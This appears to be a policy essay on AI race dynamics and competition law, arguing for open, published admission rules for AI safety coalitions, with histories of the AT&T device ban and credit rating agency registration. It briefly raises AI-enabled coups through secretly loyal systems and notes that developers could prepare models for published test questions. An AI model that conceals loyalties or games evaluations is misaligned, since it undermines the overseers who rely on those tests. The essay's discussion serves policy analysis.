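Suppose a bank protected from competition earns $10 million a year and discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, so its future profits are worth $100 million today. A gamble would add $8 million to this year's expected profit but carries a 20 per cent chance of closure, an expected loss of $20 million, so the bank lends prudently. If competition cuts its yearly profit to $3 million, its future profits are worth only $30 million. The expected loss from closure falls to $6 million, which is less than the $8 million gain, so the bank gambles.

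Hellmann and colleagues mention limits on entry as one possible remedy, but they analyse a different one, which caps the interest banks pay depositors and requires owners to put their own money at risk. A similar rule could require AI developers to carry insurance or set money aside for accidents, so that even a new firm would have something to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases even when the danger is existential.

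Concentration can also make banks riskier. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), a working paper, challenged the older theory that competition makes banks riskier. It argued that banks with little competition charge more for loans, so borrowers need higher returns to repay them, take bigger risks and default more often. In AI, a few protected developers might charge so much that hospitals and small firms turn to cheaper, poorly tested models.

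The evidence on this dispute is inconclusive. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal found that banks were less likely to fail where competition was stronger, in two very different samples. An earlier paper from the same research, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, used data on about 2,500 US banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries.

Simple comparisons between towns can mislead, because a boom attracts new banks and also changes how risky lending is. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, by Carlson, Correia and Luck, makes a better comparison using a rule from the nineteenth-century United States, where founding a national bank took twice as much capital in towns with more than 6,000 people. Carlson and colleagues found that where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew, but banks also took more risks and were more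 likely to default. This is the strongest evidence here for Keeley's side, but it also shows that protecting banks from new competitors reduces lending and local growth.

Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, gathered 598 estimates from 31 studies. On average, the estimates suggested little connection between competition and stability, though results varied systematically with how researchers defined the two. According to De Nicolo and Boyd, the older theory had already led regulators to encourage mergers that reduced competition.

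Even if Keeley was right about banks, his argument works only if a reckless firm expects to lose its charter. A government that depended on one AI developer might be unwilling to close it, much as FedRAMP approved Microsoft's cloud service despite unanswered questions about its security.

### One project, a few licences or a promise to stop competing

The most ambitious proposals would leave a single developer. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Only the consortium would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Others have suggested a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

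A government could license only a few companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives an argument for this. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

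Giving each firm more resources speeds up development, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below a certain size. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The chosen firms would then receive an exclusive benefit as well as protection from new entrants.

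But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer could sometimes improve matters by entering the race. A newcomer's effect on safety therefore depends on how it behaves, which can't be judged by counting developers. Admitting only firms willing to accept a coalition's duties is different from simply adding developers to the race.

OpenAI's charter offers a voluntary way to reduce the number of developers. As Felstead quotes it, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide which project deserved its help and whether it was close enough, so rivals can't safely rely on the promise.

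Sharing the rewards would leave more developers in the race but give each less reason to hurry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a promise by developers to give away much of any extremely large profit, and finds that firms would often benefit from joining. In Armstrong's model, sharing the winner's gains with the losers would lower e. With five teams and μ = 2, halving e from 1 cuts the risk from 67 per cent to about 45 per cent if everyone's capability is known. Cutting the number of teams to two instead lowers the risk only slightly more, to 42 per cent.

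### Power, theft and rivals abroad

The strongest objection to a single developer is the power it would give to whoever controlled it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse. AI systems could do much of the soldiers' and officials' work instead. Leaders might make the systems loyal to themselves, openly or secretly, or keep the most powerful capabilities for their own use.

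The danger of a takeover by one developer grows as the number of developers falls, because several organisations with similar models can help to detect and resist an attempt by one of them. This argument rests on scenarios, since no such takeover has happened, but the race models leave the danger out. Armstrong's model counts the winner's project as a complete success if it avoids an accident, whatever the winner then does with the AI.

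Competitors also find one another's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint pilot, and in June 2026 another company apparently warned US officials about a loophole in Anthropic's models. A single project could hire outside testers, but they would lack a rival's commercial reason to look for faults and its experience building similar models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also mentions concern that important sectors could depend on a few companies' products. A flaw in one widely used model could then cause failures in many places at once.

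Having fewer developers could reduce or increase the risk from theft. If three labs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 per cent. A single project with the same protection would face a 10 per cent chance, and a government might guard it better. But it would attract more determined spies, who could steal the whole industry's work at once.

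A national project would not bind developers abroad. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson note that merging Western developers would end the race among them but could intensify the race with China. They consider the overall balance very uncertain and tentatively conclude that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Armstrong's formulas show how a merger could fail to make the race much safer. Suppose five mildly hostile companies (e = 0.5) become two bitterly hostile national projects (e = 1). If μ = 2 and everyone's capability is known, the chance of disaster falls only from 45 to 42 per cent. A merger could do more good if pooling talent gave one side a long lead, but if the merger slowed that side down, the lead would shrink and the leader would take more risks.

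*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would increase secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead both a leading and a trailing country to accept a moratorium. If so, governments might be able to slow the race without first reducing the number of companies.

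### The conflict with competition policy

Competition law normally treats the loss of a competitor as a harm, but in the race models it can be a benefit. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this conflict, focusing on EU law, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They considered many forms of cooperation that researchers had recommended for safety, including OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor, and looked for ways to reduce the legal risk.

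EU law can allow an agreement that restricts competition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition from a substantial part of the market. Shared safety tests could meet all these conditions. An agreement among the leading developers to merge their work into one project would have difficulty meeting the last condition, even if the project were much safer.

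US law is no easier to satisfy. It forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the whole purpose of this merger would be to reduce competition. The *Professional Engineers* ruling also makes it risky to argue in court that competition itself is dangerous. Legislation could create a single project or limit licences, but the courts would then have little chance to consider whether more competitors could be just as safe.

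Later writers have mostly sought something narrower. Felstead wants the law to allow specific safety measures, with conditions that stop developers from using them as cover for collusion, but does not argue for a general exemption from antitrust law. Gan would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the paper's model does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless. The model leaves out prices and customer demand, so it cannot show what customers would lose. Choi and colleagues list reports on AI by competition authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan, and say that none systematically examined how competition affects safety.

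### Which assumptions decide the answer

The risk depends heavily on how valuable it is to be first. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a lead reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. Researchers could estimate this effect from purchase data by checking how many customers switch when a competitor releases a better model and how many stay because moving their data and software is difficult. If this difficulty is the main advantage of being first, reducing it could slow the race and help newcomers.

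Whether rivals respond to one developer's restraint also matters. UChicago News reports that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to moving more carefully. In Gan's model, they do so only partly, and may speed up if the firm slows only a little and the prize for winning is modest. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a small test of this. Researchers could compare rivals' planned and actual training dates, but they would need the companies' internal records to do it well.

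Researchers could in principle measure how competition affects safety spending. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found little evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over time. If developers reported what share of their computing goes to safety, researchers could see whether it falls when a strong competitor appears. Tests could also show whether different companies' models share flaws. The more flaws they share, the less protection a second developer offers against the failure of the first.

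The chance of catastrophe is much harder to measure, and it affects whether Gan's assumptions can hold as well as the size of the results. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes three labs race at the speed Gan assumes. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5 to 10 per cent, though they did not ask specifically about a full-speed race. Economists could count failed banks to test Keeley's theory, but nobody can compare catastrophe rates in AI markets with two developers and with five. The case for turning away a developer that accepts the same safety duties as everyone else therefore depends on a risk estimate that experts dispute.

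## What happened when closed approval systems were opened

To avoid turning away willing developers, a coalition could publish its entry conditions and admit everyone who meets them. Two American reforms of this kind had different results. In the 1970s, published tests ended AT&T's control over what customers could connect to its telephone network, and many manufacturers entered the market. In 2006, published criteria replaced case-by-case recognition of credit rating agencies, but three firms still dominate that market.

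### AT&T's ban on other firms' devices

AT&T ran most of the US telephone system and barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. One banned device was the Carterfone, which a small Dallas company began selling in 1959. When an operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, the caller could talk to someone on a mobile radio. History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967* recounts that AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines with a Carterfone, even though AT&T sold no such product. However, an exception for the Carterfone could have opened the way for devices that did compete with AT&T's own.

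The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, struck down the ban in June 1968. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968) explains that the FCC rejected the ban because it excluded harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T had argued that it needed complete control because it was responsible for the whole system. If other firms supplied parts, AT&T said, nobody would be clearly responsible for faults, and those firms would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that AT&T could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved.

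The official who heard the evidence had found the Carterfone harmless but thought that opening the network generally risked "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The Commission answered that nobody had shown this risk to be substantial. The reform therefore began by making the incumbent, AT&T, prove its safety claim. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC's Bernard Strassburg had insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the device would damage its network.

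An earlier victory for outsiders had achieved much less. In 1956 a court ruled for the makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece, and the FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T wrote a new rule that still barred devices like the Carterfone, and the FCC let it take effect, so for eleven years outsiders had a right in principle but AT&T set the terms on which they could use it.

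### From AT&T's protective device to a public test

AT&T again wrote the new terms after the 1968 decision. Customers could connect other firms' equipment, but only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. According to an FCC order, any equipment that sent control signals to the network, including the ordinary dial telephone, also had to come from the company. A manufacturer's customers therefore had to get an essential part from its main competitor.

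*The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, by History of Computer Communications, reports that there were nearly a hundred kinds of protective device by 1974. Critics said cheaper and better alternatives existed. A dispute over one answering machine suggests that direct connection could do harm, but that there were better ways to prevent it than a separate device. The machine's maker, Phonemate, wanted to connect it directly, and the FCC assumed that a machine running on four batteries could do no harm, but a design mistake meant that it could. Phonemate and AT&T settled the dispute by putting protective circuitry inside every machine, which made a separate device unnecessary.

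In October 1975 the FCC decided to let customers connect equipment directly if it met published technical criteria, now known as Part 68 of its rules. The programme had 112 pages of procedures and specifications. Equipment that had not gone through the programme still needed AT&T's device.

Some state regulators resisted the FCC's programme because they expected telephone companies to lose revenue that helped keep local bills low. North Carolina challenged the FCC's authority, while Nebraska classed private switchboards connected to local lines as telephone carriers, so they needed a state certificate. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in March 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case six months later. Outsiders had waited nine years since the Carterfone decision for a secure right to connect without AT&T's device.

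### Entry, prices and harm to the network

Entry was substantial even before direct connection became common. Carter's company had sold about 3,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966. By July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications, customers were using 1.16 million protective devices to connect equipment from outside the telephone company. Over the following years, many firms sold answering machines, cordless telephones, fax machines and modems that people could plug in themselves.

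The effect on prices is harder to judge. Arizona's telephone company had held a monopoly on such equipment, at rates set by a state commission (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1982). Those rates reflected regulators' decisions as well as costs. Electronics also became much cheaper in the same years, so simply comparing prices before and after the reform would exaggerate the effect of competition.

The best early evidence on whether customers' own telephone equipment caused harm comes from a dispute in 1973. State regulators used AT&T data to study 1,523 reported problems with this equipment and concluded that it had clearly damaged the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone company's. A count of faults in customers' equipment means little without a comparison to the company's.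 For example, if 100,000 customer-owned devices cause 1,500 faults and a million company devices cause 15,000, both are equally reliable.

That comparison could not show whether direct connection was safe, because outside equipment was still supposed to go through AT&T's protective device. But the FCC later let registered equipment connect without the device and never reversed that decision, as it probably would have if direct connection had seriously damaged the network. The standards may have prevented some of the harm that AT&T predicted, so its warnings may have had some basis.

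### Opening the register of credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. It did not define the term. Officials recognised agencies one at a time without set criteria, and newcomers struggled to become nationally known without the status. By the start of 2003, mergers had left only Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch with the status.

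Congress opened the system in 2006, and the SEC implemented the law in *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007). The SEC must now register an agency that meets the legal requirements unless the SEC finds specified grounds for refusal, such as inadequate financial or managerial resources. It normally has 90 days to register an applicant or begin proceedings to deny registration. Carrier Management (2022) reports that Demotech, which rates insurers, applied in April 2022 and was registered by July 11.

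Mondo Visione's *Seven Credit Rating Agencies Register With SEC* lists the first agencies to register under the law. At least five of the seven already had the old status, including DBRS (since 2003) and A.M. Best (since 2005). By June 2026 the SEC had 11 agencies on its register, only three of which had joined after February 2008: HR Ratings of Mexico in 2012, Demotech in 2022 and Pacific Credit Rating in January 2026.

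The three largest agencies had issued 98.8 per cent of the ratings outstanding in 2007. According to an SEC staff report (2025), they still accounted for 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023 and earned 91.9 per cent of the industry's revenue that year. Their share varied widely by type of rating.

| Type of rating | Share of the three largest agencies, end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% |
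| Financial institutions | 88.7% |
| Companies | 86.4% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% |
| Insurers | 58.6% |

Government securities make up more than three-quarters of all ratings, so the overall figure hides some competition. Excluding them, the three largest agencies' share was about 79 per cent. A.M. Best, an insurance specialist, had more ratings of insurers than any other agency. DBRS and Kroll did well in asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. In 2023 Kroll rated every bond backed by the income of an entire business, such as a restaurant chain's franchise fees.

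### Why registration changed so little

Telephone users wanted equipment that worked and that AT&T would not disconnect, so once a device passed the test, the main obstacle to selling it was gone. A credit rating agency that registers, however, still has to persuade borrowers to pay for its ratings, and borrowers want ratings that investors accept.

SEC staff describe how investors' written guidelines keep out new credit rating agencies. Many pension plans and funds require ratings from particular agencies, often naming the big three. Some bond indices do too, which affects what the funds tracking them buy. Even Fitch, one of the big three, did not get its ratings into J.P. Morgan's high-yield bond indices until the late 2010s.

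Suppose a company wants to borrow $500 million, and a new agency offers to rate the bond for $200,000 less than S&P. If some large funds aren't allowed to buy bonds without an S&P rating, the company might have to pay 0.1 percentage points more in interest to attract other buyers. That would cost $500,000 a year, so the company would lose money by choosing the new agency, even if its rating was just as accurate.

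Registration does little to overcome this problem because it is not a judgement of quality. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and according to the staff report, registration is not a "seal of approval". An applicant also generally needs large investors to certify that they use its ratings, so a newcomer still has to win customers first, much as a cloud company needed a federal sponsor before FedRAMP 20x.

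Some of the rules also burden small agencies more than large ones. To keep agencies independent, one rule bars them from issuing a rating paid for by a client that provided 10 per cent or more of their revenue in the previous year. An agency with $5 million in revenue would reach that limit with a single $500,000 client, while S&P earns billions. The SEC has given Kroll temporary exemptions from the rule. Paperwork is a smaller obstacle. In 2026 the SEC estimated that two of its main rules require 6,205 hours of work a year, or about 564 hours per agency if that total covers all 11 agencies. That is more than a quarter of one employee's year, which matters to Demotech, with three analysts, but not to S&P, with more than 1,600.

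Small and medium agencies have done much better where buyers need a rating from an officially recognised agency. Insurance regulators use such ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) lets registered agencies apply to provide them. Insurers often use private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors. By the NAIC's count, small and medium agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments.

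It is less clear whether standards held. A generous rating lets an insurer hold less capital, which gives it a reason to choose a lenient agency. Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, sent the EU's markets regulator press reports of a quarrel among agencies over ratings of private credit. The NAIC withdrew the study at the centre of the quarrel, so it remains unsettled whether smaller agencies are more lenient. SEC examiners did find that one small agency measured its analysts' performance in a way that encouraged speed without regard to quality. But the old system had not guaranteed quality either, since the three largest agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

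### Discretion under published criteria

Egan-Jones, a small agency with about 20 analysts, registered in 2007 to rate companies, banks and insurers, and in 2008 to rate asset-backed and government securities. In 2013 the SEC revoked the two later registrations after finding misstatements in the application, but allowed the agency to apply again after 18 months. Egan-Jones reapplied in October 2025.

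Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC doubted whether Egan-Jones had adequate "financial and managerial resources". The SEC refused the firm's application to rate government debt again on August 12, 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to address the concerns, and its other registrations continued.

The agency's history gave officials a reason for caution, so the refusal is not evidence of favouritism. It does show how much judgement a published criterion can leave to officials. They cannot measure whether a firm has adequate managerial resources in the way they can test whether a telephone sends too much voltage down the line. Still, unlike applicants before 2006, Egan-Jones had a deadline and a stated objection that it could try to answer.

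### What two cases cannot prove

The contrast suggests that published criteria bring in newcomers when approval was the main obstacle, but other differences between the two cases could also explain it. Demand for telephone equipment grew as businesses bought computers and needed modems. Rating agencies build reputations over decades. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove references to recognised agencies from their rules, which made registration less valuable only a few years after it became easier to get.

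Officials had already begun recognizing more rating agencies before the 2006 law, and nobody knows how many would have gained recognition without it. Neither case shows how safe it would be to open an approval system for dangerous AI models. A faulty telephone could disrupt a line and a bad rating could cost investors money, but a dangerous AI model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Which case each AI benefit resembles

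Government model testing could come closest to the telephone case, because another laboratory could repeat a test of whether a model exploits a given software flaw. But users can change how a model behaves by getting around its safeguards or training it further, while a telephone behaves much the same in every home. Publishing the exact test questions would also let developers prepare their models for them, a problem that does not arise when electrical limits are published.

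Passing one of CAISI's tests does not give a developer the right to sell anything, so the American arrangements lack the feature that made Part 68 effective. Admitting more developers to these tests would give them useful feedback but would not remove an obstacle to sales. If a law made passing a condition of release, open access to the test would matter much more. A classified test would leave newcomers in roughly the position of equipment makers before 1975, who had no published standard to design for.

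Certification could resemble either case. A newcomer that passes can compete for hospitals' business if they accept any certified model. But if their purchasing rules name particular developers, a certificate will help it about as little as registration helped a new rating agency. If certification measures safety, buyers would at least learn something about quality from it, which they don't from SEC registration.

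The market for the private auditors envisaged in the White House accord and California's SB 813 could look even more like the market for credit ratings. If insurers and investors trust only two or three auditors, registering ten more may not change which ones developers hire. The new auditors might then compete by being lenient, as critics suspect some small rating agencies do.

Trusted-partner status currently has no published criteria, like the recognition of rating agencies before 2006. Even with criteria and deadlines, officials would have to judge whether an applicant could be trusted with a restricted model. But a security company that got in would immediately have the tool it needed to compete, just as a manufacturer with a registered telephone could connect it to the network. Opening this benefit could therefore help newcomers more than opening the ratings register did.

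## Admission rules and access terms for AI safety coalitions

An AI safety coalition that wanted to be as open as the telephone register would have to publish its test and settle who may take it, what it costs, how soon applicants get an answer and what recourse rejected applicants have. Standards bodies have faced these questions for decades, because competitors who agree on a technical standard can use it to shut others out. Governments have responded with rules on openness that a coalition could partly copy.

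### Openness rules for standards bodies

US agencies often write private standards into their regulations and contracts. The White House budget office, OMB, sets the policy for this in a document called Circular A-119, which it revised in 2016. Agencies must prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards of their own unless that would be impractical or against the law. The body that writes such a standard must have five features:

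- Openness: interested parties can take part on equal terms.
- Balance: many kinds of participant have a real say, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: participants get notice of meetings, time to study drafts and an impartial way to resolve disagreements.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the body seeks general agreement, though not unanimity, and considers objections fairly.

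The circular binds agencies, not standards bodies, but it gives a body that wants the government to adopt its standard a reason to let outsiders in. OMB also tells agencies to consider whether small firms can comply with a standard, and whether fees or other conditions kept them from helping to write it. But agencies may use standards from less open bodies, a flexibility OMB kept partly for emerging technologies. The government could therefore adopt tests written by a closed AI coalition.

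Balanced voting power matters as much as open membership. Steel companies were able to pack the fire association's meeting to keep out plastic conduit because almost anyone could join the association. A coalition that gave every member one vote would run the same risk unless it also limited how many votes one industry or company could control.

The circular also gives preference to performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. An AI performance standard might limit how much a model can help someone make a weapon. A design standard might require a particular kind of filter, which would exclude a newcomer with a different safeguard that worked just as well.

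In 2004 Congress gave legal protection to standard-setting bodies that meet requirements such as openness and balance. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance is liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages. Contreras (2019) describes a dispute about which bodies qualify. NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and its member Symantec, which argued that the 2004 law ruled out per se liability. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened to oppose dismissing the per se claims, and it doubted that the organisation met the law's requirements.

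A group of AI developers that wrote the tests for their own models would raise the same doubt. The 2004 law also protects only the standards body, not the companies taking part, so developers would face some legal risk even if their coalition qualified.

The European Commission updated its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023. An agreement to set a standard will generally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

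1. All competitors in the affected markets can take part.
2. The procedure is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with the standard.
4. Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

An agreement that falls short is not automatically illegal, but the companies must work out whether it harms competition. One example in the guidelines closely matches the objection to exclusive benefits. In it, a body publishes a widely used safety standard whose specifications exclude a new entrant's equally good product for no objective reason. The Commission considers such a standard likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for an exemption.

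The third condition is hard for a safety coalition to meet because the coalition exists to have its members accept duties. A coalition could meet it by certifying models that pass its tests and leaving members free to sell other models without a certificate. If members promised never to release an untested model, the coalition would fail the condition and would have to justify the promise by its benefits or ask for legislation. Openness rules can therefore guide how a coalition admits newcomers, but following them does not make every joint restraint lawful.

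### How FRAND terms work for patents

FRAND terms became common because a standard can make a patent worth far more than the invention it covers. Suppose several companies offer ways to connect a phone to a network, and the best one saves $1 a phone compared with the next best. Before a standards body chooses, the owner of the best method can charge about $1 more than its competitors. Once manufacturers have designed their phones around it, switching might cost them $10 a phone, so the owner can demand nearly $10 or refuse to license a competitor, which economists call hold-up.

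To prevent hold-up, the European Commission wants standards bodies to adopt a standard only after patent owners promise in writing to license their patents to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise also binds anyone who later buys the patents. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that standards bodies adopted such obligations in response to similar conditions in the earlier EU guidelines.

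A FRAND promise is weak because it sets no price. Standards bodies do not have to check whether a fee is fair, so disputes go to courts or arbitrators. The guidelines suggest several methods, such as comparing the fee with what the owner charged before the standard existed, or estimating the value of all the patents in a standard and then one owner's share. These methods can give very different results. In *Microsoft v. Motorola*, Motorola sought as much as $4 billion a year for patents used in wireless and video standards. In 2013, more than two years after Microsoft sued, a US judge set the fee at about $1.8 million a year, and an appeal lasted until 2015.

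A patent user can also benefit from delay by dragging out negotiations while using the technology without paying. An AI start-up applying for a test or access to a restricted model does not benefit from delay, because it gets nothing until the coalition agrees.

A promise of fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) access to an AI safety coalition's benefits should lead to fewer disputes about price than the same promise for patents. A safety test has a cost in staff and computing that an accountant can check, whereas an invention's value has no natural measure and the Commission considers cost a poor guide to patent fees. For bodies with the sole right to test compliance, the guidelines call for a fee that is "reasonable and proportionate to the cost of the compliance testing".

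Deciding what counts as discrimination would be harder. Sharing a model that finds security flaws may be dangerous, which is seldom true of licensing a phone patent to one more manufacturer, so a coalition would need to treat applicants differently according to how well they can protect the model. Whoever resolved a dispute would have to decide whether the difference in treatment matched a difference in risk.

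### Terms for each benefit

The table shows how a coalition might apply FRAND terms to four benefits. The periods are illustrative.

| Benefit | Who qualifies | Fee | Deadline | Refusal and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing slots | Any developer whose model exceeds a published capability threshold and who agrees to wait for the result | Cost of the test, scaled to revenue | Admission decision in 15 days, results within another 60 | Written reasons; independent reviewers can order a retest |
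| Threat information | Any developer or hosting company that can protect the information and reports its own incidents | A small share of running costs | Urgent warnings reach everyone at the same time | A named security gap, with a right to reapply after fixing it |
| Early model access | Organisations that pass a common security check, ranked by a published measure of public benefit | Cost of the check | Decision in 30 days; the head start ends on a fixed date | Unclassified summary of the reasons; a reviewer with a clearance sees the rest |
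| Certification | Any model that passes this test or an equivalent one | Cost of the test | Decision in 60 days | The limit that the model failed; appeal to a body outside the coalition |

Every row sets a condition, so a developer that refuses the duties still gets nothing. None of these conditions depends on whether an applicant competes with an existing member, a test the Supreme Court stopped the Associated Press from using.

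The European Commission describes a case in which producers of essential medical products want to share data through their trade association to prevent shortages, which could put producers outside the association at a disadvantage. The Commission suggests opening the arrangement to every manufacturer of the product, including non-members. A consultancy collects the sensitive figures and returns only combined results. An AI coalition could similarly share threat information through a neutral office, which would pass on warnings about jailbreaks after removing release dates and product plans, since competitors who exchange details of future products run a serious legal risk.

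Accepting equivalent tests would make a certificate less exclusive. In a 1995 EU case, a Dutch certification scheme barred certified crane-hire firms from using uncertified subcontractors. The Commission reasoned that such a ban might not restrict competition if the scheme was completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other schemes. By the same reasoning, a group of hospitals that agreed to buy only certified AI models would face less risk under competition law if it also accepted a comparable British or Japanese test.

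### One application under two systems

A hypothetical company with 40 employees plans to release an open-weight model. It spends $2 million a month, has $36 million in cash and earns $4 million a year. It wants government experts to check the model for hacking and biological dangers before release. An early check matters more for an open-weight model than a closed one, because the company cannot recall the weights after people have downloaded them.

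Under discretionary admission, the company writes in January to the testing office, which has published no criteria. The office asks for a briefing in February, then gives its limited staff time to two large developers, and declines the application in June without explanation. By then the company has spent $10 million, though some of that paid for other useful work. It does not know whether the office thought it too small, distrusted open-weight models or ran out of testers, so it cannot tell what to change.

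The public may lose more from the refusal than the company does. Unlike exclusion from a market, exclusion from a voluntary test doesn't keep a developer's product from being released. With 13 months of cash left, the company will probably release the model untested. If the model is dangerous, the refusal has removed the best chance to find out in time.

Under published criteria, the company can check whether it qualifies. Its model must score above a set level on a public screening test for dangerous abilities. The company must also protect the model from theft, hold back its release until the results arrive, and report later accidents. The office has 15 days to admit or refuse the company, then 30 days to start the test and another 30 to finish it, so the company waits at most 75 days.

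The full test costs $300,000. The fee is 1 per cent of yearly revenue, up to the full cost, so a company with $4 million in revenue pays $40,000. If the office tests 20 such companies a year, it needs another $5.2 million to cover the remaining cost. Five large developers could cover that for about $1 million each. The fee schedule should also count the revenue of parent companies, or a large developer could reduce its fee by applying through a small subsidiary.

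The deadline is worth more to the company than the discount. The company spends $2 million a month, so the full $300,000 fee equals less than five days of spending, while the maximum wait of 75 days equals about $5 million of spending. A coalition that offered generous fee reductions but set no deadline would leave the company exposed to the larger expense of waiting.

Suppose the testers remove the model's safeguards, as any user of an open-weight model could, and the model fails because it gives useful help in making a dangerous virus. The office names the limit that the model exceeded but does not reveal the test questions. The company can retrain the model without the relevant data, offer it only as a closed service, or appeal. If it appeals, reviewers with security clearances could check whether the office had applied the same limit to larger developers.

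Someone must also decide what happens if the office misses its deadline. Automatic approval would be dangerous, because an overloaded office would certify models that nobody had tested. The office could instead pay a licensed private tester to do the work. It could also test models strictly in the order that developers apply, so that large developers also have to wait and have a reason to lobby for more testers, which would help everyone in the queue.

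Free testing for small companies would be simpler than a scaled fee, but its cost would be harder to control. If 200 companies applied, full tests would cost $60 million a year, and many of the models would pose no serious danger. The screening test keeps the budget manageable, but whoever sets the passing level can still favour incumbents by setting it so high that only their models qualify for free testing.

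### Thomas's self-regulatory organisation

Who governs the coalition matters because it has the power to set such levels. Thomas has the most detailed governance plan. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, and American developers would help write those rules. For now, a frontier developer would be any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. The government supervisor, not the organisation, would control that threshold.

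Member companies would elect the industry's governors on the board instead of each holding a seat. Thomas argues that elected representatives are less able to push rules that favour one company. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, the industry governors would need at least two independent votes to pass a rule.

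Elections protect members from a single dominant company better than they protect newcomers from a group of incumbents. If five incumbents and two newcomers each have one vote for each industry seat, the five can fill them all by voting together. FINRA, the stockbrokers' organisation, reserves some of its board seats for small firms, and an AI body could do the same.

The method of choosing independent governors has a similar weakness. A candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants this so that the industry respects the independent governors, but it would also let incumbents block a candidate known for defending small firms. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint one over the industry's objection.

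Thomas would let the supervisor ask the organisation for a rule on a particular subject by a set date, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The supervisor could use this power to obtain a fair admission procedure that incumbents had no interest in writing. A developer that lost a dispute could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. That is much better than no appeal, but a start-up with 13 months of cash might not last through all three stages.

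The 40-person company would have no vote, because its model falls far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the company might still depend on Thomas's public register of open-weight models. Companies could deploy only registered models, so registration would amount to a licence. Thomas's plan sets no deadline for clearing a model, and adding one would matter more to small developers than any change to the board.

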